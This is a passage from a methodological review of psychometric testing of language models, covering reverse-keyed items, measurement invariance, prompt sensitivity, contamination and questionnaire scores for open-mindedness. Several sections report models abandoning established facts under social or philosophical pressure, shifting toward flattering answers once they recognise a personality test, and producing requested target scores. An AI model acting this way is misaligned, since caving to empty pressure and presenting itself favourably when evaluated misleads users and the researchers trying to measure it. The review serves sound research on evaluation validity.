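| People | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Models | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the people and the models both score 4 and look equally open-minded. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the people still score 4, but the models score 3 after the researcher reverses the ratings on the reverse-keyed items.

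Real models behave much like the invented ones. Meyer and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers to forward-keyed and to reverse-keyed personality items, then correlated the two averages. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across people, as expected if people respond to content, but from +0.61 to +0.81 across models. Meyer and colleagues estimated the share of variation due to bias as (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is the correlation, so a positive *r* means that bias accounts for more of the variation than the trait does.

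The same bias inflated the models' apparent reliability. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers became less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but consistency was about zero on balanced ones.

Invariance also fails if the trait influences answers more strongly in one group than in the other. Sühr and colleagues examined the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", from a personality inventory's open-mindedness scale, which measures a broader trait than actively open-minded thinking. The item's loading, which is the strength of its connection to the trait, was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explained 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and 6 percent of the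 variation in GPT-4's. However, the runs all came from one model, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The result is therefore more useful as an example of how to check invariance than as evidence about models in general.

A model's score can also match the human average for trivial reasons. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested answered every personality item with the same number. A model that answered 3 throughout the 13-item AOT questionnaire would score 47, just above the midpoint of 45.5. A score near the human average, like those Zhou and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence that a model shares the human trait.

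Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute over an index of "emancipative values" used in international surveys. The index fails the invariance test between countries, but its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. Questions about revising one's "beliefs" had a similar problem with religious and secular respondents. Invariance can therefore fail among people too, and its failure does not rule out studying a single model over a range of situations. But the failures in Meyer and colleagues' data are severe, because answers that correlate negatively in people correlate positively in models, so it makes little sense to compare such scores with human averages.

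### Who is the respondent?

A human respondent is one person, but "the model" can mean the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the weights together with a prompt and settings, or a character that the prompt describes. The same weights could answer as a careful research assistant or as an eighteenth-century doctor who never doubts bloodletting. A low score for the doctor would describe that character rather than the assistant.

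*EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge one another's answers against stated values, estimated how much scores depend on the character a model is prompted to play. Five models each answered under five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The prompt accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores and the model for 21 percent. The prompt's share would probably have been smaller if the five prompts had been more alike. Some differences between models persisted whichever prompt they were given.

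Giving a model a character can also change its questionnaire answers without a matching change in its other behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that prompts assigning a demographic identity shifted models' questionnaire answers in the direction expected for that group, but caused no such coherent shift in the probabilities the models assigned to different texts.

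The right respondent to test depends on the test's purpose. Someone who consults a chatbot deals with the model's weights, the company's prompt and the settings together, so a test of that combination is most useful to them. A researcher who wants to attribute open-mindedness to the weights has to show that it persists when the prompt changes.

### Does a model have views to be open-minded about?

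Open-minded thinking includes weighing evidence against one's own view, which requires having a view. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to some of the best-established facts. They used five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Each model began by rejecting the claim and then faced up to 20 challenges in one conversation, none of which offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or arithmetic. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model's convictions were only statistical products of its training, so it could not really know anything.

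All eight models from October 2025 abandoned their position, usually within three to eight turns. DeepSeek's reasoning model declared the Earth flat after the user asked it to "be vulnerable". Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, better resisted appeals to friendship, but the philosophical arguments still worked on them. In general, the models kept their position while they had a rebuttal and abandoned it when they ran out. People are supposed to treat such basic beliefs differently, and usually go on believing that the Earth is round even when they can't answer a clever sceptic.

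The experiment establishes less than its title may suggest. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment in even one of five runs. The results therefore show that the models could be talked out of these facts, but not how often this happens. A model might also have been playing along. The researchers discouraged this in their prompts and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they could not rule out that a model was pretending without saying so.

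A test of open-mindedness needs empty objections as well as sound ones, because a model that abandons its arithmetic when a user asks for trust is not being open-minded. If a model changes its answer after 60 percent of sound objections and 55 percent of empty ones, only the five-percentage-point difference is a sign that it responds to evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalism, the view that believing something means being disposed to speak, act and reason in certain ways. Many dispositionalists add that beliefs must work together with desires to guide action. The paper applies this view to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party acted in ways that tended to bring the party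 about, and its behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the goal. A chatbot that merely repeats a fact may not have beliefs that guide action in this way. But a test of how models treat evidence doesn't require belief in this full sense, only a stated answer that stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

### Defining a disposition by behaviour

Researchers can therefore accept much of the criticism and still test models, provided they make no claim about inner life. Calling a wine glass fragile, for example, means only that it breaks easily when struck. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes treating the dispositions of AI systems in a similar way, inferring them from behaviour across prompts, contexts and tasks. A model can then be suggestible or well calibrated without holding beliefs or being aware of these traits.

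On this approach, a model is open-minded if it adjusts its answer about as much as it should when given sound evidence against that answer, and as readily as when given equally strong evidence for it. The pattern has to hold across subjects, wordings and users. Whether it does is an empirical question. If models that revise mistaken medical diagnoses are no more likely than others to revise mistaken engineering diagnoses, there is probably no general disposition to measure. Psychologists ran into this problem with people, whose myside bias on one issue predicts little about their bias on another.

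This answers much of Borsboom's objection. The attribute is a pattern that researchers can check for, and something in the trained network must produce it. But the definition could become circular. Saying that a model kept a wrong answer because it is closed-minded explains nothing if "closed-minded" just means that it keeps wrong answers. The disposition is useful as an explanation only if it predicts what the model will do in situations other than those used to define it.

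Such a pattern may not appear in behavioural tests. Meyer and colleagues also gave their models tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Someone who likes risk should choose the risky lottery whether its label is A or B. Many models instead favoured a particular label or position, and their apparent consistency disappeared on balanced tasks. The researchers leave open whether human tests are unsuited to models or whether models have no stable dispositions of this kind.

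### Which human items survive

Items about handling evidence can mostly be turned into observations of what a model does, while items about feelings or social life mostly cannot.

| Human item | What to observe in a model |
|---|---|
| "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" | How often sound and unsound objections change its answer |
| "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" | Whether it looks for evidence against its own answer without a request to do so |
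| "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom" | Whether it withholds a conclusion while important facts are missing |
| "I worry about the future" | No clear equivalent |
| "I like to go to parties" | No clear equivalent |

Questions about "my beliefs" are a borderline case because it is unclear which of a model's many possible statements the phrase would cover. The Cognitive Reflection Test and the Scientific Reasoning Scale transfer easily because their correct answers are the same for every respondent, but they partly or mainly measure ability. Kahan's table of crime figures also has a correct answer, but his experiment needs participants with political loyalties. If a prompt assigns the loyalty, the model is again answering as a character.

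Items about inner life can distort a whole set of scores. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between them. This dimension was related to items about inner life and to social desirability. Much of the difference between models' scores on human questionnaires may therefore reflect how readily they describe themselves as having feelings, rather than the many traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

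Models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have to decide how to record the refusals. Contreras cites refusal rates of nearly 30 percent on standard human scales. Sühr and colleagues recorded refusals as "neutral", which makes a refusal look like a moderate opinion. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven instruments to nine models in Chinese and English, and recorded an item as missing if the model still had not answered it after a fixed retry procedure. Recording refusals as missing is better, because the pattern of missing answers can show which questions do not apply to a model.

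### Proposals for valid tests

Under Lin's dual-validity framework, researchers must establish both what a score means and whether an experiment justifies its causal conclusions. Stronger claims require more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort articles by topic must show that it does so accurately and reliably. Calling the model open-minded requires evidence that the score reflects open-mindedness, and using it as a substitute for human participants also requires a close match with human data. The most demanding claim, that the model explains human thinking, requires evidence about its internal processes.

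The question about cause and effect matters because models infer a lot from small changes. In one experiment that Lin describes, researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, and the model inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too. Similarly, a model given an unwelcome study may infer that the user disagrees with its answer. If the model then changes that answer, the cause could be the study or the user's apparent opinion.

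*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns the framework into six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits. Researchers first redefine the construct in terms of what a model can do. Conscientiousness, for example, becomes following instructions carefully and organising answers, with no reference to self-discipline. Researchers then write scenarios in which the model must make observable choices, and avoid published wording because the model may have memorised it.

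Each scenario also needs parallel versions that differ in wording but test the same thing. In one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to 0 when researchers changed the story so that an object was on a box instead of in it. Testing only the original story would have wrongly suggested that GPT-4 could do this kind of reasoning reliably.

Under Lin's workflow, an instrument succeeds if its scores are stable across repetitions and parallel versions, its items group as the theory predicts, and its scores predict relevant behaviour. Comparing models' average scores with people's also requires evidence of measurement invariance. Until such evidence exists, Lin recommends a modest name for whatever the test measures. Lin's example is "self-referential response consistency" instead of "LLM selfhood". Similarly, a test of open-mindedness might at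 first be called a test of "answer revision after contrary evidence".

Sühr and colleagues would rather build tests for AI from scratch. They want researchers to decide which models a test is for, find how those models actually differ, and base the scoring on those differences. Success would mean correctly predicting results that could easily have turned out otherwise, such as which of ten models will be slowest to abandon a mistaken diagnosis. Finding that a model's personality scores resemble the human average would not count, because if the scores had been different, researchers could have said that the model had a different personality.

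Some methods designed for models have produced encouraging results. Lin reports that one measure of hidden positive or negative associations correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. But designing a test for models is not enough, since Contreras's questionnaire was written for them and still failed to predict human ratings of their behaviour. For open-mindedness, Lin's suggestion to start from the human construct seems reasonable. The rules for weighing evidence do not depend on having a body or a childhood, so more of the construct applies to models than with anxiety or extraversion.

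### Closed and changing models

Even a well-designed test may not support general conclusions if the model being tested keeps changing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for closed models, which companies run on their own computers without releasing the weights. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60 percent between March and June 2023. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

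A closed product may also contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and several models. If it handles contrary evidence well, outsiders cannot tell whether the language model or another component is responsible. They often cannot see the probabilities the model assigns to its answers either, and the confidence it states when asked may not match them.

Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models adequate for showing that something can happen. GPT-5-mini's failure to revise its answers in the experiment with invented objects is evidence that a model can fail this way, even if OpenAI later changes GPT-5-mini. Closed models are not enough to support claims about how models generally treat evidence, or why. Researchers can download an open-weight model, keep an exact copy and run it without hidden components, which makes their results repeatable. But those results may not apply to the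 closed products that hundreds of millions of people use.

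## What models score on the questionnaires and tests

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure these dispositions in models. It covers many kinds of rationality, from emotion regulation to bidding in auctions, and includes an AOT questionnaire, the Scientific Reasoning Scale and a seven-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its critical thinking disposition questionnaire covers willingness to adjust beliefs to new evidence and the habit of evaluating evidence thoroughly.

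### Average open-mindedness, perfect reasoning

The table shows raw scores for people and six models. R1-Distill is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. The last row comes from six problems about withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives.

| | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill |
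|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOT questionnaire | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Critical thinking questionnaire | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Scientific Reasoning Scale | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Withdrawing conclusions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The raw scores run from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). For example, an average questionnaire rating of 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 6 would become (4.6 − 1) / 5 = 0.72. The main charts by Zhou and colleagues compare each score with a human average from earlier publications, showing better-than-human scores in orange and worse ones in blue.

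This second step can make small differences look important. GPT-4o scores below the human average on the AOT questionnaire by only 0.01, equivalent to a twentieth of a point on a six-point scale. The comparison also leaves out how much people's scores vary, so readers can't tell whether o1's lead of 0.14 on the critical thinking questionnaire puts it slightly above the average person or above nearly everyone.

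Five of the six models score between 0.71 and 0.73 on the AOT questionnaire, so it hardly distinguishes them. Every model answered all the Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles correctly, while people averaged 21 percent, so that test doesn't distinguish the models either. Memorised answers may have contributed to the perfect scores.

The models are also old, so these scores may not hold for current models. The 20 in the main comparison date from 2022 to 2024 and include Google's Bard, Meta's Llama 2 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in an appendix, but these are only slightly newer.

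### Measures that should agree

If the questionnaires measure dispositions, related ones should give related results. For example, a respondent who strongly prefers careful analysis would normally also like thinking hard. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on a questionnaire about preferring rational thought, well above the human average of 0.60, but it scored below people on need for cognition, the inclination to take on and enjoy demanding thinking.

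The two results may be compatible. The questionnaire on rational thought covers both how good respondents think they are at analysis and how much they engage in it, and Zhou and colleagues combined the two parts. GPT-4o may have rated its ability highly and its enjoyment less highly. If so, the combined score is a poor measure of disposition.

Other self-descriptions are also hard to reconcile. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-4 rated itself as more inclined to intuitive thinking than people rate themselves, although the models generally preferred rational thought too. All of them rated their decision-making as more rational than people rate theirs, but most also described themselves as avoidant, dependent on others and spontaneous. These answers aren't strictly contradictory, since people can be analytical in some situations and impulsive in others, but they make it unclear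 what kind of thinker the scores describe.

The models' self-descriptions also agree poorly with the test closest to this report's subject. R1-Distill has the highest scores on both the AOT and the critical thinking questionnaires, but it solved only one of the six problems about withdrawing a conclusion, making it one of the two worst models on that test. DeepSeek-V3 solved four, though its AOT score was ordinary. Six problems are too few to rank the models reliably, and solving them takes logical ability as well as willingness to change one's mind.

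### One tendency behind 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gives a reason to distrust questionnaire scores more generally. It covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and questionnaires on subjects from anxiety to religion. Each request contained a single item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The main prompt told the model it was completing a psychometric questionnaire and asked for one number.

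The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, giving the most weight to the items that best reflected its main pattern of answers. They then applied principal component analysis to the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores. If the questionnaires had nothing in common, each component would account for roughly 2 percent of the variation, or somewhat more by chance. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent, the second for 12.0 and the third for 6.8.

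The 47.1 percent describes variation in the questionnaire scores, not in the individual answers, which vary in ways the scores leave out. The scores use weights calculated from the models' answers instead of the questionnaires' official scoring rules. Even so, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the component at an absolute value above 0.50.

The collection includes three questionnaires about thinking style, the Need for Cognition Scale, the Personal Need for Structure Scale and the Need for Closure Scale, but no AOT questionnaire. Need for closure is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, nearly the opposite of willingness to postpone a conclusion. The Need for Closure Scale had a correlation of 0.913 with the component. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which psychologists use to detect people who describe themselves too favourably, had a correlation of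 0.910.

Two scores that are both so closely related to a third must also be related to each other. The weakest correlation these figures allow is

0.913 × 0.910 − √((1 − 0.913²) × (1 − 0.910²)) ≈ 0.66.

So the models' scores on the Need for Closure Scale, which asks about wanting definite answers, correlate at 0.66 or more, again ignoring the sign, with their scores on a questionnaire about flattering self-description. A researcher who had used only the Need for Closure Scale could easily have mistaken this shared variation for a difference in thinking style.

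Models from the same company can score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50. The highest score was 8.05, so the two OpenAI models differ by nearly two-thirds of the full range. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54. The data do not show which differences in training or deployment are responsible.

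### What the shared tendency consists of

To interpret the component, the researchers asked three psychology students to rate 300 questionnaire items on six properties. The students did not know the hypothesis or see the models' answers. For the 289 items that the researchers could match to the component, two of the properties helped predict how strongly an item was related to it. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings and mental imagery, while models that scored low tended to agree more with items that make the respondent look good.

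A second experiment supports the part about inner life. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human would, variation between models on a typical item fell by about 61 percent. Items about inner speech, imagery and empathy were among those where it fell most. A score built from the items where variation fell correlated at 0.864 with the component. Apparently the models predict similar human answers but differ in how far they attribute human experiences to themselves.

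All six properties together accounted for only 22.1 percent of the differences in how items related to the component, and some of the most closely related items don't fit this explanation. For example, agreement with "I often act on the spur of the moment" went with low scores, although the statement is not flattering. The researchers suggest that post-training may teach models to give agreeable answers and to avoid presenting themselves as human, but they did not test this.

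The item with the strongest positive correlation, 0.829, was "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion." It comes from the inventory of desirable responding, but it could also appear in a questionnaire on open-mindedness. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, includes AOT items about whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness and about sticking to one's opinions despite contrary evidence. A model's answers to such items may therefore reflect the shared tendency too.

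### How to read a single open-mindedness score

If an AOT questionnaire were as closely related to the shared component as the Need for Closure Scale is (0.913), the component would account for 83 percent of the differences between models' scores (0.913 squared). If the questionnaire also had a reliability of 0.90, another 10 percent would be random error, leaving only about 7 percent for anything specific to open-mindedness.

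The same calculation can be applied to one model, with scores expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely models typically differ. If a model's position on the component is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, in the direction that goes with high AOT scores, its expected AOT score is 0.913 × 1.5, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average. If it actually scores 1.6 standard deviations above average, it looks exceptionally open-minded, but the way it answers questionnaires in general already explains all but about 0.2 of that lead.

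These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how closely AOT scores are related to the component. A shared component could also be a real general disposition. People's scores on many different mental tests correlate, and psychologists do not conclude that the tests measure nothing. But this component is a poor candidate for a general disposition to treat evidence fairly, because it is related to claims of inner experience and to flattering self-description.

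A researcher using an AOT questionnaire should therefore also give the same models several unrelated questionnaires and subtract from the AOT scores what the shared component predicts. If the remaining differences between models are stable and predict how the models treat evidence, the AOT questionnaire measures something useful. Without this check, a high score could mean that a model is open-minded, that it prefers admirable answers, or both.

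### A study that found the scores valid

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and 248 people a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. The items were divided into three groups, covering how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon.

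The researchers tested the answers for three kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that items meant to measure the same thing correlate with each other. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 passed, but Llama 2 did not, with a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.41 for the items about buying intentions. Discriminant validity means that each group of items is more closely related to its own construct than to the others, and all four models passed. They tested predictive validity by using the answers about usefulness and ease of use to predict the answers about buying intentions. The usefulness and ease-of-use answers explained 44.3 percent of the variation in buying intentions for GPT-4o and 18.4 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with 59.9 percent for people.

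These results are much less surprising given how the researchers obtained the answers. Each model gave almost the same answers every time, even at different temperature settings, which left too little variation to analyse. The researchers therefore started each of 500 runs per model by choosing one question at random and assigning it a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all the earlier questions and answers in its context.

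Suppose a model begins one run by strongly disagreeing that recommendations make shopping more enjoyable. If it continues the text sensibly, it will probably also disagree that they make shopping more interesting. In a run that begins with strong agreement, it will probably agree with both. Over 500 runs, the two items will correlate strongly, although the model has no attitude to shopping that changes from run to run. Items with less similar meanings will correlate less, which produces discriminant validity as well.

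The design therefore tests whether a model knows which answers usually go together. This is a reasonable test of what Li and colleagues call psychological reasoning, which they define partly as the ability to mimic human answers consistently. Differences in this knowledge would also explain why the more capable models did better. But the design does not show that a questionnaire measures a disposition of the model itself, because a model could use the same knowledge to give consistently open-minded AOT answers in one run and consistently dogmatic ones in the next.

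Li and colleagues' claim of predictive validity rests only on predicting some questionnaire answers from others, as the study did not observe any purchases. They also claimed external validity because usefulness and ease of use were both positively related to buying intentions in models and in people. But ease of use mattered far more than usefulness in people (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness mattered more in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o).

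### Answers that look good

Separate models do show stable differences when tested without an assigned first answer. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine models every questionnaire five times in each language. Answers varied much less between repetitions with the same model than between models, so the researchers could identify the model from its pattern of answers and omissions.

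The profiles also had much in common. On average, the models scored above the midpoint on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and fairness, and below it on dominance and sadistic impulses. Such consistent answers could come from stable dispositions or from a habit of giving admirable answers. Some profiles were less complete than others. The models left 13.3 percent of items unanswered overall, with 17.2 percent unanswered in English and 9.5 percent in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 left nearly 38 percent unanswered, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left about 2 percent.

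Social desirability bias is a particular concern for open-mindedness questionnaires, because it is obvious which answer looks good for a statement like "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions." In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) measured this bias with a 100-item personality questionnaire, varying how many items they gave the model at once. They ran their experiments in 2023 on models such as GPT-4.

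When GPT-4 was given 20 questionnaire items at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the more admired end of all five personality traits. Conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile. Most other models showed a smaller shift, though it was generally greater in larger and more recent models.

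The models seem to have responded to signs that they were taking a personality test. After five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized that the items came from a personality questionnaire more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was answering a personality questionnaire had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. Presenting items separately therefore reduces the bias, but a prompt that mentions a personality test can bring it back.

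A habit of agreeing with everything does not fully explain the result. When Salecha and colleagues reversed all the items, the change in GPT-4's scores fell by about half. Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items helps remove agreement bias, as Meyer and colleagues found, but a model can still choose the admirable answer to both kinds.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), Okada, Furukawa and Bunji tested a possible remedy on nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They wrote descriptions of 50 invented people with known personality profiles and asked each model to answer as each person. They told the models to answer honestly in one version and to make the best possible impression in the other.

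With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The researchers then paired the same 60 statements so that the two in each pair were about equally desirable but concerned different traits. The model had to indicate which statement was more accurate, and by how much. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

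The paired format recovered the personality profiles less accurately, although most of its scores still correlated at 0.50 or more with the intended ones. It also produced half as many answers, which may explain some of the loss. The experiment shows that models can distort their answers when told to, but it does not show how much they do so without being told. For open-mindedness, a similar questionnaire could ask whether a model is better described as reconsidering its conclusions or as explaining them clearly. Because both are admirable, the model's choice would reveal more than its agreement with either description alone.

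### Wording, labels and order

Answers can also depend on details that should not matter. Lin cites work in which changing details such as option labels or the order of definitions altered models' answers more than 70 percent of the time. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared such effects with the differences a questionnaire is supposed to detect. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, each playing five different characters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the character description, instructions, items and option labels, and combined them into 625 prompts for every character and item.

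The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five answers under different prompts. They measured the distance between two prompts as the average number of steps probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If a model is certain to answer 4 under one prompt and 5 under another, the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, the average distance between equivalent prompts was between 0.50 and 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

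In most models, changing the instructions or the answer labels (for example, from 1–5 to a–e) had a larger effect than rewording the items or the character description. For many items, these irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of character. The study tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, all without reasoning, so the effects may be smaller in larger models or with reasoning turned on. The character descriptions may also have contained too little information about personality to affect some answers.

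The effect on a total score depends on which way the individual ratings shift. If new option labels raised every rating on the 13-item AOT questionnaire by half a step, the five forward-keyed items would add 2.5 points and the eight reverse-keyed items would subtract 4, for a net fall of 1.5 points. If the labels instead moved every answer half a step towards open-mindedness, the total would rise by 6.5 points. The number of reverse-keyed items can therefore also affect how much a wording change moves the total.

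Evidence on the effect of option order is mixed. Schwager and colleagues did not vary the order. Jung and colleagues found that reversing it changed most of one small model's answers, but *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, found an average change of only 0.03 when it reversed the options on its rating-scale questions. Larger changes in opposite directions could cancel out in that average, so the result is more reassuring about a group of models than about any one of them.

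*The Ethics Engine* (2025) argues that models can be measured even though their answers depend on wording. If a model gives ten different answers to ten versions of a question, the average can still reveal an underlying tendency, and the spread shows how much the answers depend on wording. This is a good reason to use many versions of an open-mindedness questionnaire. However, averaging only removes effects that differ between versions. Salecha and colleagues found about the same social desirability bias after paraphrasing their items, so averaging over a hundred paraphrases would not remove it.

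## What models already know about the tests

Psychologists publish their tests, scoring rules and results, so this material may appear in the enormous amounts of text used to train language models. Contamination is a model's exposure to this material during training. Paraphrasing a questionnaire changes its words, but a model may still identify what the questions are about.

A model's training data may include the test items, in which case the model can answer the lily-pad puzzle without working it out. The data may also include descriptions of what the items measure, which would let the model choose the admirable answer to a statement about open-mindedness even when the wording is new. They may include the scoring rules, such as which items are reverse-keyed, and the published findings, which could lead the model to reproduce a human bias it would not otherwise show.

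### Measuring familiarity with questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 21 models knew the items, constructs and scoring of four popular questionnaires. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questionnaires covered personality, values, moral judgement and the "dark" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

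| What the model had to do | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Similarity 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Supply the most informative word of an item after the researchers hid it | 39% correct | 79% | None available |
| Choose from a list the trait that an item measures | 0.94 out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 with five traits |
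| State how many points each answer earns | Error of 0.44 points | 0.01 | 1.60 on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that produces a requested score | Error of 0.45 points | 0.10 | 1.73 on a five-point scale |

The similarity figure measures how close the model's text is in meaning to the real item, so a close paraphrase also scores high. Its baseline is the similarity between the item and a generic description of the trait. Han and colleagues could not say how well a model with no prior exposure would do on the hidden words. They suggest comparing each model with the weaker ones in the group, although those may have seen the items too.

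The last two baselines assume random answers. On a five-point scale, a random answer misses a target of 1 or 5 by 2 points on average, and a target of 3 by 1.2 points. Han and colleagues asked for all three scores, so the baseline is (2 + 1.2 + 2) / 3, or about 1.73 points. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average across the four questionnaires, and its error on the five-point personality inventory rounded to zero.

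Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 nano missed the requested score by 1.21 points on average. GPT-4o's estimates of how many points each answer earned were off by 0.10, but it still missed the requested scores by 0.77.

### Hitting a target score

A model could use this knowledge to choose its score on the 13-item AOT questionnaire. For example, respondents rate the item "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom" from 1 to 6. The item is reverse-keyed, so its score is 7 minus the rating. To get the top score of 6, a model has to answer 1, and to get a score of 2, it has to answer 5. If it aimed for the top score but didn't account for the reversal, it would answer 6 and score 1.

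The same method works for the total. A model reaches the maximum of 78 by answering 6 to the five forward-keyed items and 1 to the eight reverse-keyed ones. To look like an average person, it could answer 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, which then score 5 each. Its total would be 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 = 60, or about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the human average in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues.

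### Memory or comprehension?

Han and colleagues interpret their results as strong evidence of contamination, but the five measures do not all support this. When models tried to recall the items, their answers were on average no more similar to the actual wording (0.31) than a generic description of the trait was (0.32), so there is little sign that the typical model had memorised the items. GPT-5 is an exception, with a similarity of 0.56 (0.67 on the personality inventory) that is hard to explain without memorisation. This recall test can also miss exposure, since a model may have read an item many times without being able to recite it by number.

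The nearly perfect scores for naming an item's trait are even weaker evidence of memorization. Someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can tell that being talkative has more to do with extraversion than with neuroticism. The scoring tests have the same problem, because the prompts named the trait and told the model to apply reverse-coding where necessary. A model that understands English and follows instructions could do well without having seen the questionnaire before. Researchers could separate memory from comprehension by repeating the tests with newly written items. If models identified the traits of the new items just as well, the original result would mostly reflect comprehension.

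A model that works out the admirable answer can distort its score as easily as one that remembers it, so the distinction matters less for interpreting scores than it may seem. But the experiment shows only that models can produce a requested score, not that they adjust their answers to reach one when they answer normally. Similarly, psychologists don't conclude that everyone fakes their answers to a questionnaire just because people can.

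None of the four questionnaires measures a reasoning disposition, and nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of AOT items. Models have very likely encountered these items, since articles and websites reproduce them along with the scoring. Signs of contamination were stronger for the personality and values questionnaires than for the two less-cited ones, so models may recall the more specialised AOT items less exactly, but picking the admirable answer would hardly require exact recall.

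### Classic reasoning problems

Puzzles provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change a problem and check whether the model still solves it. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) used new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer that the rice cooker costs $160, when it costs $80. GPT-3 could not have copied either number from the famous bat-and-ball puzzle.

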